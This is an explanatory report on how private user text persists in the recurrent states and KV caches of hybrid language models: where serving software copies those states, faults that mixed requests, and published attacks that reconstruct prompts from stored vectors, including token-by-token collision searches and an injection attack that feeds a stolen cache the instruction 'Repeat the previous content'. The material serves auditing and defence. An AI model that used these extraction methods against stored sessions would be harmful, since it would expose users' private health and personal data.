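# Private Information in the Recurrent State of Language Models: Leakage, Deletion and Handling Rules

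## What a recurrent state is and how private text enters it

A recurrent state is a fixed-size block of numbers in which some language models summarise all the text they have processed so far in a session. The model updates the block with each new piece of text and uses it to produce the next one. Attention, an older design that is still common, keeps a separate entry for each piece of text, so its memory grows with the session. Several of the largest open models of 2026 are hybrids that combine the two designs.

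Suppose a woman begins a session with a hybrid model by writing that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder and asking whether she can add ibuprofen. She then asks some twenty harmless questions about things like train times and recipes, and stops. The attention layers still hold an entry for every word of her first message, unless the server has discarded them. The recurrent layers instead hold one block of numbers that her first message helped to set and that every later question has altered. If she comes back tomorrow, the service can resume from what it has kept without processing the first message again.

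In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their synthetic sessions opened with one of four private conditions, followed by 24 turns of public conversation. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the input from a model's internal numbers, on states from before the public turns. After all 24 turns, the probe still identified the correct condition for 42.2% of 128 people whose sessions were not used in training. It scored 21.1% in matched sessions with the private condition swapped out, and guessing would give 25%. The probe was far from reliable, but its accuracy shows that the state still held some information about the condition.

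Anyone who runs, audits or sets rules for such a system therefore faces three questions. Can someone learn about the lithium by obtaining the state, or only by watching what the model does next? Can the operator remove the detail if the woman asks? Who may hold the state, where, and for how long? These questions have familiar answers for a text log, but a recurrent state contains no text to search, redact or delete, so the answers depend on how the state works.

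### Entries per token and entries in common

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then produces the reply one token at a time, a phase called decoding. Both phases write to the model's memory, so the memory takes in replies as well as prompts. The prompt usually contains more than the user's latest message. Fu and colleagues point out that services also add the private instructions that govern the assistant and personal facts from the user's earlier chats. Private text can therefore enter a session even when the user has typed nothing private.

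The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. From this vector, an attention layer computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. The key serves as a label for matching the token, and the value holds the content that it contributes to later tokens. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The server stores old keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

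Since the KV cache has one entry per token in each attention layer, an operator can find the entries for "lithium" by counting positions. A server can also get the cache for any shorter opening of the session by cutting the list of entries where that opening ends (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *PrefixChain*). Entries for later tokens may still be influenced by "lithium", because the model computed them with that word in its context, but each entry corresponds to a known position in the text.

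A recurrent layer also computes a key, a value and a query for each token, but it doesn't keep them in a list. It multiplies the key and value into a matrix and merges that matrix with the one it already holds, so all tokens share the same entries. Serving software can't cut the final state back to an earlier one, so it saves copies of the state as it processes the text.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in recent Qwen models, also keeps a small buffer of recent inputs, called the convolution state. It uses this buffer to blend each token with the tokens just before it, then updates the recurrent state. In Qwen3.8-27B, the buffer covers the last three tokens. At the end of the example session, it would hold vectors for the end of the last exchange, which earlier context may have influenced.

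### The update rule

Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, a study of deleting single records from a session, writes the update in a general form:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + bₜ

Sₜ is the state after token t in one head, a head being one of several units that work side by side in a layer. The rows of this matrix correspond to the coordinates of the value, and its columns, or channels, to those of the key. Aₜ determines what becomes of the old content, and bₜ is the new write. To read, the layer multiplies the state by the current query, giving Sₜqₜ. Designs differ in their choice of Aₜ and bₜ:

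| Update | Aₜ (old content) | bₜ (new write) | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | I (unchanged) | vₜkₜᵀ | Early linear attention |
| Decay | aₜI, with aₜ between 0 and 1 | vₜkₜᵀ | Mamba-2 |
| Delta rule with decay | diag(gₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | βₜvₜkₜᵀ | Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention |

Tokens can share entries in a recurrent state because each write is added to what is already there. In a toy state with two channels and one-number values, a first token with key (1, 0) and value 4 makes the state (4, 0). A second token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10 adds (6, 8), which makes the state (10, 8). A query of (1, 0) now returns 10, although the value stored under that key was 4. Someone who sees only (10, 8) cannot tell which part came from which token. The heads in Qwen3.5-2B, by contrast, have 128 channels, enough for many keys that barely overlap, so a single write can stay readable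 after a good deal of later text.

**Decay.** An additive state can never let go of anything. Mamba-2 therefore multiplies the old state by a gate before each write. A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the model computes from the current token to set how much of something passes through. (The Mamba literature has other names for the key, value and query, but the parts they play are the same.)

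The loss compounds with every token, so a channel that keeps 99% of its content at each token retains 37% of a write after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. A channel that keeps 99.99% retains 90% after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 10,000. The lithium message might disappear from one part of the state before the soup recipe is finished and remain almost intact in another until the session ends. Because the gates change with every token, the design does not set a fixed retention period, and how much real models forget has to be measured.

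**The delta rule with decay.** The layer first decays the old state, then looks up what the state returns for the current key, and writes a share of the difference between that and the new value. The write gate βₜ sets the share. If the toy state is again (4, 0) and a token arrives with key (1, 0) and value 10, then, ignoring decay, an additive layer stores 14. A delta layer with its write gate at 1 stores 10, which fully replaces the old value. With the gate at 0.5 it stores 7, of which 2 come from the old value. *Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of someone who has moved from Paris to Rome. Decay can weaken the stored link to Paris, but only a new write can store the link to Rome. Gated DeltaNet uses one decay gate for a whole head, so all the entries in gₜ are equal, while Kimi Delta Attention has a separate gate for each channel.

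Under this rule, a later statement with a similar key can overwrite a private one far more thoroughly than decay would. But the rule also moves old content between channels, which makes it harder to delete. In an example from Ramesh, a single update with decay and write gates of one half, and a key that points equally at two channels, turns an old contribution of (1, 0) into (3/8, −1/8), so content that began in one channel is now in both. After hundreds of such updates, an early fact no longer has its own location in the state that an editor could find and erase.

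Private text also enters the state indirectly, by influencing what later tokens write. In a fictional case of Ramesh's, a physician mentions a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia and later asks the assistant to summarise the case. The request does not contain the word "pneumonia", but the model processes it with a state that the diagnosis has already changed, so the request's keys, values and gates can come out differently. The fading arithmetic above covers only the original write, and the later writes it influenced may remain even after the original has decayed to nothing.

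Video models offer some indirect evidence that hybrids absorb earlier material in this way. In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ran models once on a full video and once on only its most important tokens, then compared the vectors of those tokens between the two runs. With 256 frames, at 41% of the model's depth, the vectors differed by an angle of 45.2° in a Nemotron hybrid and 22.2° in an attention-only Qwen model. A wider angle means the kept tokens had taken in more from the discarded ones. The attention-only model also showed a considerable effect, and the two models differ in more than their recurrent layers, so recurrence may not explain the whole gap between them.

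Test-time-training memories, a related design, store the session in the weights of a small network that the model keeps training as it reads. Bui and colleagues note that the delta rule amounts to one such training step per token. In these memories, a private fact is stored in network weights rather than in a matrix of sums, and the same three questions apply.

### How large the state is

The size of a recurrent state follows from the model's layout. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-2B-Base lists 24 layers, of which 18 are Gated DeltaNet layers with 16 heads each, and every head holds a matrix of 128 by 128:

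18 × 16 × 128 × 128 = 4,718,592 numbers

Fu and colleagues extracted exactly that many numbers from the running model. The count is the same after ten tokens as after a million. The state takes 9 MiB at 16 bits per number and 18 MiB at 32 bits, the default given in *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5*, a Modular documentation page for serving software.

The six attention layers each have two key-value heads of dimension 256, and so add 6,144 numbers to the KV cache for every token. The cache overtakes the recurrent state at 768 tokens, or a few pages of text. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens it is about 341 times as large. Larger models cross over later, as figures from Qwen's card for its biggest Qwen3.8 model and from Wang and colleagues show:

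| Model | Recurrent state at 16 bits | KV cache of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 9 MiB | 768 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | about 75 MiB, with convolution state | about 1,200 tokens |
| Kimi K3 | about 222 MiB, with convolution state | about 8,200 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 276 MiB | 3,072 tokens |

A recurrent state is small compared with a long KV cache but much larger than the text itself, so the common description of it as a compressed history can mislead anyone assessing a privacy risk. Qwen3.5-2B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so 18 bits are enough to identify each token, and a session of 1,000 tokens fits into little more than 2 kB. The state is about 4,000 times that size. Even a session of a million tokens, the most the model can be extended to, would fill only about a quarter of the same space. Limited space is therefore no reason to expect the state to lose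 private details. Whether it loses them depends on what the trained gates and keys preserve, which only testing can establish.

### Which models carry a recurrent state

The design attracts developers because it saves memory and speeds up decoding. Ramesh cites the original results for Kimi Linear, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which used up to 75% less KV cache than a matched attention model and decoded up to six times as fast at a context of a million tokens. Because of savings like these, the design has spread from research models to some of the largest open releases.

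From Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with attention, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a release note on the model's support in the SGLang serving software. Qwen4-Max, introduced on 16 November 2026, keeps Gated DeltaNet and pairs it with a form of attention that skips data not needed for the answer, as Deutscher reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (2026). By 4 December, Alibaba had also released the weights of a smaller model for local use, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as having the latest Qwen architecture. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from July 2026, uses Kimi Delta Attention, according to Kimi's announcement.

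NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba-2 with attention, and IBM's Granite 4.0-H models are hybrids with Mamba-type layers. Falcon-H1 and MiniMax-M1 are also hybrids, while RWKV-7 uses no attention. A small model does not always have a small state. The smallest Granite that Fu and colleagues tested has only 350 million parameters, but its state contains 5.5 million numbers, more than the state of Qwen3.5-2B.

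A model's family name does not reliably show whether it has a recurrent state. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, an overview of attention designs, K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, used a form of attention with compressed entries, as did the rival GLM-5. An operator who upgrades from K2.5 to K3 may therefore acquire a recurrent state without intending to. For open models, the configuration file shows whether there is one. In Qwen3.5, one setting gives the interval at which full-attention layers occur, and every layer in between is recurrent. If the maker of a closed model does not publish its layout, the auditor has to ask the maker for it.

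## Where copies of the state are kept and who can reach them

Once an operator knows that a model carries a recurrent state, they need to find every copy of it. A session needs only one copy to continue, but serving software makes others, mostly to save work on later requests. If the woman who asked about lithium uses a large service, a server processes her first message and writes the resulting state to GPU memory. The software can then copy that state to a cache, the server's main memory, another machine and a file.

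### Live states and checkpoints

In ordinary decoding, the GPU loads the state, updates it and writes it back at every token (tridao.me, *ReplaySSM*). Of the two best-known open-source serving engines, SGLang keeps recurrent states and the KV cache in separate pools (PyTorch, *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang*, 2025), while vLLM takes blocks for both from one shared pool (PyTorch, *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM*, 2025). In vLLM, a block that held one user's recurrent state can therefore hold another user's keys and values a minute later.

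Even the live state can have short-lived duplicates. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a method that uses little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. If the model rejects the third draft token, the session has to return to the state it had after the second. Both engines store a separate state for each drafted token to make this possible.

Prefix caching creates longer-lasting copies of the state. It stores the results of processing the start of a prompt so that a later request with the same start can skip that work. This helps chat services at every turn, because each new request repeats the conversation so far.

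Each update overwrites the recurrent state, so the server cannot truncate it to an earlier position as it can a KV cache. A saved state can only be used to resume from the exact position where it was saved. If the woman edits her fifth question, the server needs a copy of the state from before that question, or it has to process the conversation again from the start. These saved copies are called checkpoints, and each contains the recurrent and convolution states of every recurrent layer.

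A session can have many positions worth saving. Wang and colleagues examined 256 runs of a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, and found an average of 49 such positions per task, with a maximum of 109. Every checkpoint saved after the lithium message summarises that message. Deleting the latest checkpoint leaves the rest, and the earliest of these may be the most revealing, since less later text has weakened or overwritten what she wrote.

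The engines save states at different positions in the text. By default, vLLM saves one every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B (Wang and Wang, 2026, *FrontierReplay*). A 10,000-token session on the Qwen model passes 18 of these points. vLLM sets the interval so that one state takes as many bytes as the attention entries for the same stretch of text, so switching models can change the number of copies even if no one changes a setting.

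SGLang saves a checkpoint where a request ends and where two prompts with a common start diverge. Its default checkpoint interval is 8,192 tokens, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). When a new request matches a checkpoint, SGLang copies the saved state into that request's buffer and leaves the original in the cache.

How long a checkpoint survives depends mainly on demand for memory. SGLang discards the least recently used items first and tracks recurrent states and KV entries in separate lists, so either can outlast the other. Wang and colleagues tested Marconi, a cache manager that favours checkpoints likely to save the most computation, on a busy server with 128 active coding sessions. Marconi held only 86 checkpoints on average, fewer than one per session. On a quiet server, a least-recently-used rule would not remove the woman's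 checkpoint while there was still room for it.

### Newer ways to store a prefix

Checkpoints take up so much memory that several designs from 2026 try to shrink or replace them. An auditor needs to know which design a server uses, because some store the inputs to recurrent layers, which have separate entries for separate tokens, as a KV cache does.

| Design | What it stores besides the KV cache | For how long |
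|---|---|---|
| vLLM default | Full states on a grid | Until the server needs the space |
| SGLang default | Full states at request ends and branch points | Until least recently used |
| PrefixChain | Compressed states | Until evicted, but records that others depend on stay |
| FrontierReplay | Full states, and layer inputs for up to 1,024 tokens | States by priority, inputs while it builds a checkpoint |
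| SuffixReplay | Layer inputs for one token in 16 | No set period |
| ReplaySSM | One state and the latest inputs, during decoding | Inputs until their buffer fills |

PrefixChain, the system built by Wang and colleagues, uses a method from video compression. It stores an occasional complete state and only approximate changes for the checkpoints in between. This makes checkpoints 31 to 56 times smaller, and in the same memory the system kept up to 12 times as many positions as Marconi. Such compression leaves more copies of a session in the cache, and probably for longer. The stored changes also leave out most of the older content, so the lithium message might be easier to read from a change that covers it than from a full state. The tests measured speed and accuracy and did not check this.

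FrontierReplay temporarily records the inputs to the recurrent layers while the model processes a prompt. It then repeats only the recurrent updates to produce a checkpoint at a chosen position. Wang and Wang found this checkpoint bit-for-bit identical to the state from ordinary processing. When memory runs short, the system first drops checkpoints whose KV entries are gone, then those replaced by a later checkpoint in the same conversation. It protects branch points that earlier requests have reused. A checkpoint covering a shared document or a service's private instructions can therefore remain after the conversations that used it have ended.

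SuffixReplay, the system built by Liu and colleagues, saves some of the vectors that enter the recurrent layers, but no recurrent states. When a request matches, it rebuilds an approximate state from the most recent of these vectors. On Qwen3.5-4B, a match at 10,000 tokens would use 500 stored positions, which span the last 8,000 tokens. If the lithium message came in the first 2,000, the rebuild would skip it. The session would still retain information from the message, because the KV cache has entries for it and the model computed many of the later vectors from context that included it.

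Wang and Wang found that approximating the state with SuffixReplay lowered accuracy by 13% to 17% on contexts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. Exact states may therefore retain useful content from before the stretch that SuffixReplay replays, but some of the loss could be because it skips most tokens within that stretch.

While the server writes a reply, ReplaySSM collects the keys, values and decay factors of the latest tokens in a small buffer and leaves the state in GPU memory unchanged. When the buffer fills, it merges them into the state and clears the buffer. It undoes a rejected draft by only moving a pointer, so data from text the user never saw can stay in memory until something overwrites it.

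### Copies in main memory, on other machines and in files

GPU memory is scarce, so servers move cached data to the memory of the host, the computer that contains the GPU. Some copy it well before they need the space. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes software that sends each finished page of attention entries to host memory while still serving that page from the GPU. Two copies then exist, and emptying the GPU removes only one. Support for copying recurrent states to the host depends on the software and its version. In December 2025, SGLang's developers still listed host-memory caching for hybrid models as future work.

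llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, uses host memory by default. The llama.cpp server manual gives a default of eight checkpoints for each slot, which is the place a session occupies on the server. It also sets aside up to 8 GiB of main memory for cached prompts unless the operator sets that limit to zero. Main memory can end up on disk as well, since an operating system that runs short of it may move some of the contents to a swap file.

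Large services often use some machines for prefill and others for decoding. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu) describes how vLLM's decoding machine reads the recurrent and convolution states directly from the prefill machine's memory. When the transfer finishes, the decoding machine notifies the prefill machine, which frees its blocks. SGLang sends the final state as one continuous block once prefill is complete. vLLM's support originally covered Mamba-2 hybrids such as Nemotron and has since been extended to Qwen3.5 (vLLM, 2026).

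The sender's copy stays in memory after its block is freed, because freeing a block only makes it available for reuse. The receiver may keep a copy too. In May 2026, NickLucche (2026) proposed a fix for a bug that had stopped decoding machines from ever reusing the Mamba states in their own prefix caches. The fix also gives each decoding machine a working store of past sessions, which an inventory of only the prefill servers would miss.

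Local tools can also save a session as a file. The llama.cpp server does this only if the operator specifies a folder for the files. llama.cpp's *Tutorial* shows how to save the session in slot 0 and load it into slot 1, where it continues without processing the text again. It also warns that the web address used for these operations could pose a security risk on production systems. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine but requires no access key, so an operator who opens it to a network has to add one.

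These files contain recurrent states as well as KV entries. *llama : session saving and reloading for hybrid models* records the change that added recurrent states for hybrids in llama.cpp, and docs.rs' *llama-cpp-2 0.1.146*, which documents a programming library for llama.cpp, lists an option for working with the recurrent part alone. The code in Hugging Face's *llama memory recurrent* handles Mamba and RWKV models in the same way, so the same precautions apply to an RWKV session saved with llama.cpp. An auditor should also check whether a file includes the session's tokens, because anyone who can read them can recover the text without analysing the state.

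A program that "clears" the state may not erase it. In the same code, the clearing function always marks the stored sessions as empty, but it overwrites their numbers with zeros only if the caller requests it.

### Faults that mixed requests

These copies are safe from other customers only if the software tracks which block belongs to whom. In early 2026, developers submitted pull requests (proposed code changes) that reported several faults in how vLLM handles recurrent states. The reports describe garbled or wrong output, but none describes a user receiving another user's readable text.

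**The shared null block (pull request 33937).** vLLM uses block number 0 as a placeholder that belongs to no request, but the code that updates Mamba states expects empty places to be marked −1. In *Fix mamba cache mode null-block padding*, Yu (2026) argued that this code could therefore read and write block 0 for several requests, mixing their states. Yu had seen LFM2, a hybrid model from Liquid AI, occasionally produce nonsense, including long runs of the symbol that stands for an unreadable character. The nonsense stopped when Yu turned off prefix caching or applied the pull request's change.

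A reviewer who tried to reproduce the problem found the zeros only while the server was recording its GPU operations at start-up, never during real requests. Yu's later traces supported this finding, since the zeros disappeared when the server ran without such recordings. The discussion lapsed, and the pull request closed in June 2026 without being merged into vLLM. The cause of the garbled output remains unsettled.

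**Leftover numbers in reused blocks (pull request 35219).** When vLLM gave a block from a Mamba-type layer to an attention layer that stored numbers in a shorter format, the old bits could be read as "not a number", a special value that spreads through any calculation it enters. The attention code hid unused positions by multiplying them by zero, but zero times "not a number" is still "not a number". *Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU* (vadiklyutiy, 2026) explained that one request's leftovers could spoil the results of others this way, and that the accuracy of the largest Qwen3.5 model declined over time.

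The fix, which vLLM adopted on 10 March 2026, fills newly assigned attention blocks with zeros in hybrid models. In a test on a small Qwen model, zeroing took about 1% of a prefill step and 0.1% of a decoding step. A full-size test showed no measurable slowdown, so speed is a weak argument against zeroing.

The fix was meant to restore accuracy, and it has gaps as a privacy measure. An early version erased blocks as soon as a request released them, which broke the prefix cache because it relies on released blocks keeping their contents. The final version erases a block only when an attention layer is about to use it, so a finished session's data can remain in GPU memory until then. It does not erase blocks assigned to Mamba layers, on the grounds that those layers overwrite their full state at each step.

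This fix does not zero cache blocks for attention-only models. *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec* (pull request 43741, by ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org) proposed extending the fix to those models after identical prompts produced different outputs under load. The tests confirmed the differences on the old version but did not run the corrected version end to end. A related entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, rates the problem as low severity and marks it as disputed (*CVE-2026-7141*, 2026). An outside party suggested a harmless cause, which is that the server groups requests differently each time and this changes how it rounds numbers.

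**Stale table entries (pull request 37728).** vLLM keeps a table of the blocks each request uses. A group of GPUs that finished before the others ran a dummy request to stay in step, and the empty places in that request could point to the block of a request that had already ended. In *Fix Mamba state corruption from referencing stale block table entries*, minosfuture (2026) traced replies made up of token number 0 to this fault. Since 24 March 2026, vLLM has cleared a request's row when the request finishes.

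Other faults had similar effects. In an early layout of the shared pool, writing a Mamba state to one block corrupted a different block in the attention layers. Josephasafg (2026) reported that vLLM sometimes cached Mamba blocks before they were complete, so later requests loaded an incorrect state. While extending transfers to Qwen3.5, vLLM's developers also found that timing errors in moving KV blocks reduced accuracy to zero.

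If a fault passed one user's intact state to another user's request, the model might produce a fluent reply that drew on the wrong conversation. Garbled output is relatively easy to notice, but neither user would necessarily recognise this error. An auditor should therefore test for mixing directly, by placing distinctive made-up facts in one session and checking whether they influence other sessions running at the same time.

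### Who can reach each copy

A server with a prefix cache looks up each saved state by a hash, a short code computed from the text, so a customer can reuse a state only by sending the same opening. Reusing it reveals no text the customer didn't already have, although a faster reply can show that someone sent that opening before. People who handle the memory, the network or the files can reach saved states without knowing the text, unless the operator encrypts or isolates the copies. These people may include the operator's staff and the staff of a cloud company that rents out the machines.

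| Observer | Copies within reach | What the observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every copy on machines under its control, and usually the session text | All stored numbers, including any that remain after the text is gone |
| Fellow tenant (another customer on the same server) | None by design | Own replies and their timing, and possibly garbled output after a fault |
| Receiver of a transferred state | The states and KV entries of each session it receives | All the numbers needed to continue those sessions on the same model |
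| Thief of a saved file | The session up to the moment of saving | The saved numbers, with unlimited time to analyse them or to load them into the same model and ask questions |
| Ordinary user | None | Own messages and the model's replies, which may reflect private text that the service added |

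## Reconstructing the text of a session from stored numbers

A stolen session file may hold the model's numbers but none of the user's text. Recovering the text from those numbers is called inversion. It works almost perfectly on attention models if the attacker also has the model's weights. For recurrent states, the most direct evidence comes from one study of small models, which recovered short sentences well but longer passages only in part. Attention models are easier to attack because they keep separate numbers for each token, so an attacker can check guesses one token at a time.

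### Why an attention model's numbers identify the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the vectors inside standard attention models preserve the whole prompt. Two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at their last token, a property called injectivity. Several privacy schemes have assumed that nobody could turn these vectors back into text.

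The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide only where d(θ) is zero. The model's operations are smooth enough to make d a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so d is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of being in the set where d is zero, and ordinary gradient descent keeps that probability at zero.

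Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also allows differences too small for a computer to register, so Nikolaou and colleagues checked real models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, counting any distance below 0.000001 as a collision, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

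Even if only one prompt fits a vector, an attacker has to find it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10²⁵⁵ prompts of 50 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, needs one layer's vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

### Searching one token at a time

These models process text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. SipIt uses this to split one impossible search into many small ones:

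1. The attacker runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model until one produces the stored vector for position 1.
2. The attacker keeps that token and tries candidates for position 2, comparing each result with the second stored vector.
3. The attacker continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

Once the attacker has recovered "I take", for instance, only "lithium" should reproduce the next vector. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt needs at most 6.4 million trials. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to pick promising candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

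Stored vectors rarely match recomputed ones exactly, because GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) introduced a search that tolerates these differences. Their companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), explains that the search accepts a token when the distance between its recomputed vector and the stored one is below a threshold. The search starts with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, which reduces the work to about 100 candidates per position. Recovering a 50-token prompt takes about two minutes. The rare failures mostly involved line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words.

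*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method, tested on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. For each position, the method adjusts an artificial vector until the model's output matches the stored one, then looks for the nearest real token. With more steps and a longer list of candidates, the share of 10-token prompts recovered exactly rose from 66.9% to 97.5%. SipIt recovered all the prompts in the paper's comparison and ran at least 27 times as fast.

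Most of their errors fell on common words such as "the" and "of", whose starting vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered most accurately. In the lithium message, this attack would be more likely to miss "for" than "lithium". Słowikowski and Majewski also found that an attacker can check whether a recovery succeeded without seeing the original text, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the results with the stored vectors. A single wrong token increases the mismatch by many orders of magnitude.

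Inversion can work even on long prompts and deep layers. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) adjusted all of a prompt's starting vectors together until the model reproduced the vectors stored from one layer. They measured success with an F1 score, which is 100 when the recovered and original tokens match. They recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a score of 86.88. Some errors replaced a word with a related one, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", so the text remained readable but a detail could be wrong.

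Dong and colleagues also attacked models without using their weights. They sent their own prompts to a model, recorded the resulting vectors and trained a translation model to turn vectors into text. This reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens but did much worse on code when trained on general text. When they instead used the weights of a related model, the score was at most 43.

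### Reading the KV cache

A server normally discards the vectors in these attacks soon after using them, but it keeps the KV cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 samples of real chats to test three ways of recovering text from the cache.

A stored value v is a token's vector x multiplied by a weight matrix W, so an attacker can sometimes undo the multiplication by computing x = vW⁻¹. In the first layer, this gives the token's starting vector, which the attacker can look up in the model's vocabulary to identify the token. The method recovered the text almost perfectly from the first layer of LLaMA-7B, an older model. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which, like most newer models, shrinks its keys and values to save memory, so the multiplication has no unique inverse. It also failed in deeper layers, where each vector mixes a token with its context.

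First-layer values can reveal tokens even when nobody can undo the multiplication that produced them. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Shuffling Fails* that in many models these values depend only on the token, so an attacker can calculate the value for every token in the vocabulary once and use the results as a dictionary. Yi and colleagues used such a dictionary to recover tokens from caches protected with KV-Cloak, Luo and colleagues' scrambling method, when the server reused its secret settings.

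**Matching cache entries.** Luo and colleagues' collision attack works like SipIt but compares keys or values. It needs the cache from only one layer, which can be any layer. The attack recovered only part of the text with a fixed threshold for accepting a match, but recovered it almost perfectly once Luo and colleagues tuned the threshold. An attacker can do this tuning by running known prompts through the model.

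In the injection attack, the thief loads the stolen cache into the same model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The attack needs the cache of every layer and gave less accurate text, but it takes only one request.

The results below are for attackers who had the target model's weights. The similarity score measures closeness in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Study | What the attacker holds | Model | Result |
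|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Vectors of one layer | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% to 100% of 1,000 prompts exact, up to 50 tokens each |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Vectors of one layer | GPT-2 small | All of 100 prompts exact, 20 tokens each |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Vectors of one layer | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | All tokens correct in 50 prompts, 10 tokens each |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Vectors of the last layer | GPT-2 small | 66.9% to 97.5% of prompts exact, 10 tokens each |
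| Dong and colleagues | Vectors of the middle layer | Llama-3-8B | F1 of 97.88 on 25 long mental-health prompts |
| Luo and colleagues, tuned collision | KV cache of one layer | Five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | Similarity of 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Luo and colleagues, injection | KV cache of all layers | The same five models | Similarity of 0.42 to 0.77 |

The tuned collision attack depends on how closely the attacker's weights match those of the target model. When Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B using the original model's weights, the attack scored 0.89 in the first layer and 0.26 in the middle one. With the weights of a separately trained model, it failed completely. Keeping the weights secret may therefore slow an outsider who steals a cache from a closed model. It does not protect against the operator's own staff, and anyone can download the weights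 of an open model.

Few of these tests measured personal details separately. An auditor who wants to do so can use the test set in *PANOPTICON* (Thornton, Pritom and Gupta, 2026). It contains 67,718 artificial prompts, averaging about 60 tokens, in which made-up people ask for help with matters such as health, money and official documents. Automatic rules label the personal details in each prompt, with some errors.

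In their own trial on this set, Thornton and colleagues used a simplified attack on Llama-3.1-8B and recovered only 1% to 2% of the tokens from the last layer. Thomas and colleagues had recovered nearly every prompt from layer 26 of the same model with a better method. The prompts and layers differed, but a gap this large suggests that a low score can result from a poor attack. An auditor should first confirm that an attack works on a case where recovery is known to be possible.

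### Why the search fails on a final recurrent state

Suppose the thief has only a recurrent state, saved after N tokens. The thief can try every candidate for the first token and calculate the state S₁ that each would produce. But the file contains only Sₙ, the state after N − 1 further updates, so the thief has nothing to compare S₁ with and can't test a first token without also guessing the rest of the session. The thief must again compare whole texts, and the number of possible texts is multiplied by the vocabulary size with every token.

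Working backwards is also difficult. The update rule can be rearranged to remove the last token:

Sₙ₋₁ = (Sₙ − bₙ)Aₙ⁻¹

This works only if Aₙ has an inverse and the thief knows what the last token wrote to the state. The thief has to guess that token, and a wrong guess also gives a matrix of the right size. In deeper layers, the write and the gates depend on earlier text that the thief has not yet recovered.

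Different texts can produce the same state. In the earlier toy example, an additive layer reaches (10, 8) from the same two tokens in either order, or from a single token with key (0.78, 0.62) and value 12.8. Real states contain millions of numbers, so such coincidences should be far rarer, and the final state may well identify the text uniquely. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem does not cover recurrent layers, but it shows that one vector of fixed size can be enough to identify a prompt. However, the thief lacks a way to confirm part of a guess. Someone might find one in the algebra of a particular layer, especially for short texts.

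Many stored sessions contain more than a final state, and some of the extra data would bring the token-by-token search back:

- **The KV cache of a hybrid.** Its attention layers keep entries for each token. Recurrent layers also process text from left to right, so each entry still depends only on the text up to that point. The collision attack should therefore work if the thief runs candidates through the whole hybrid, although Luo and colleagues tested only attention models.
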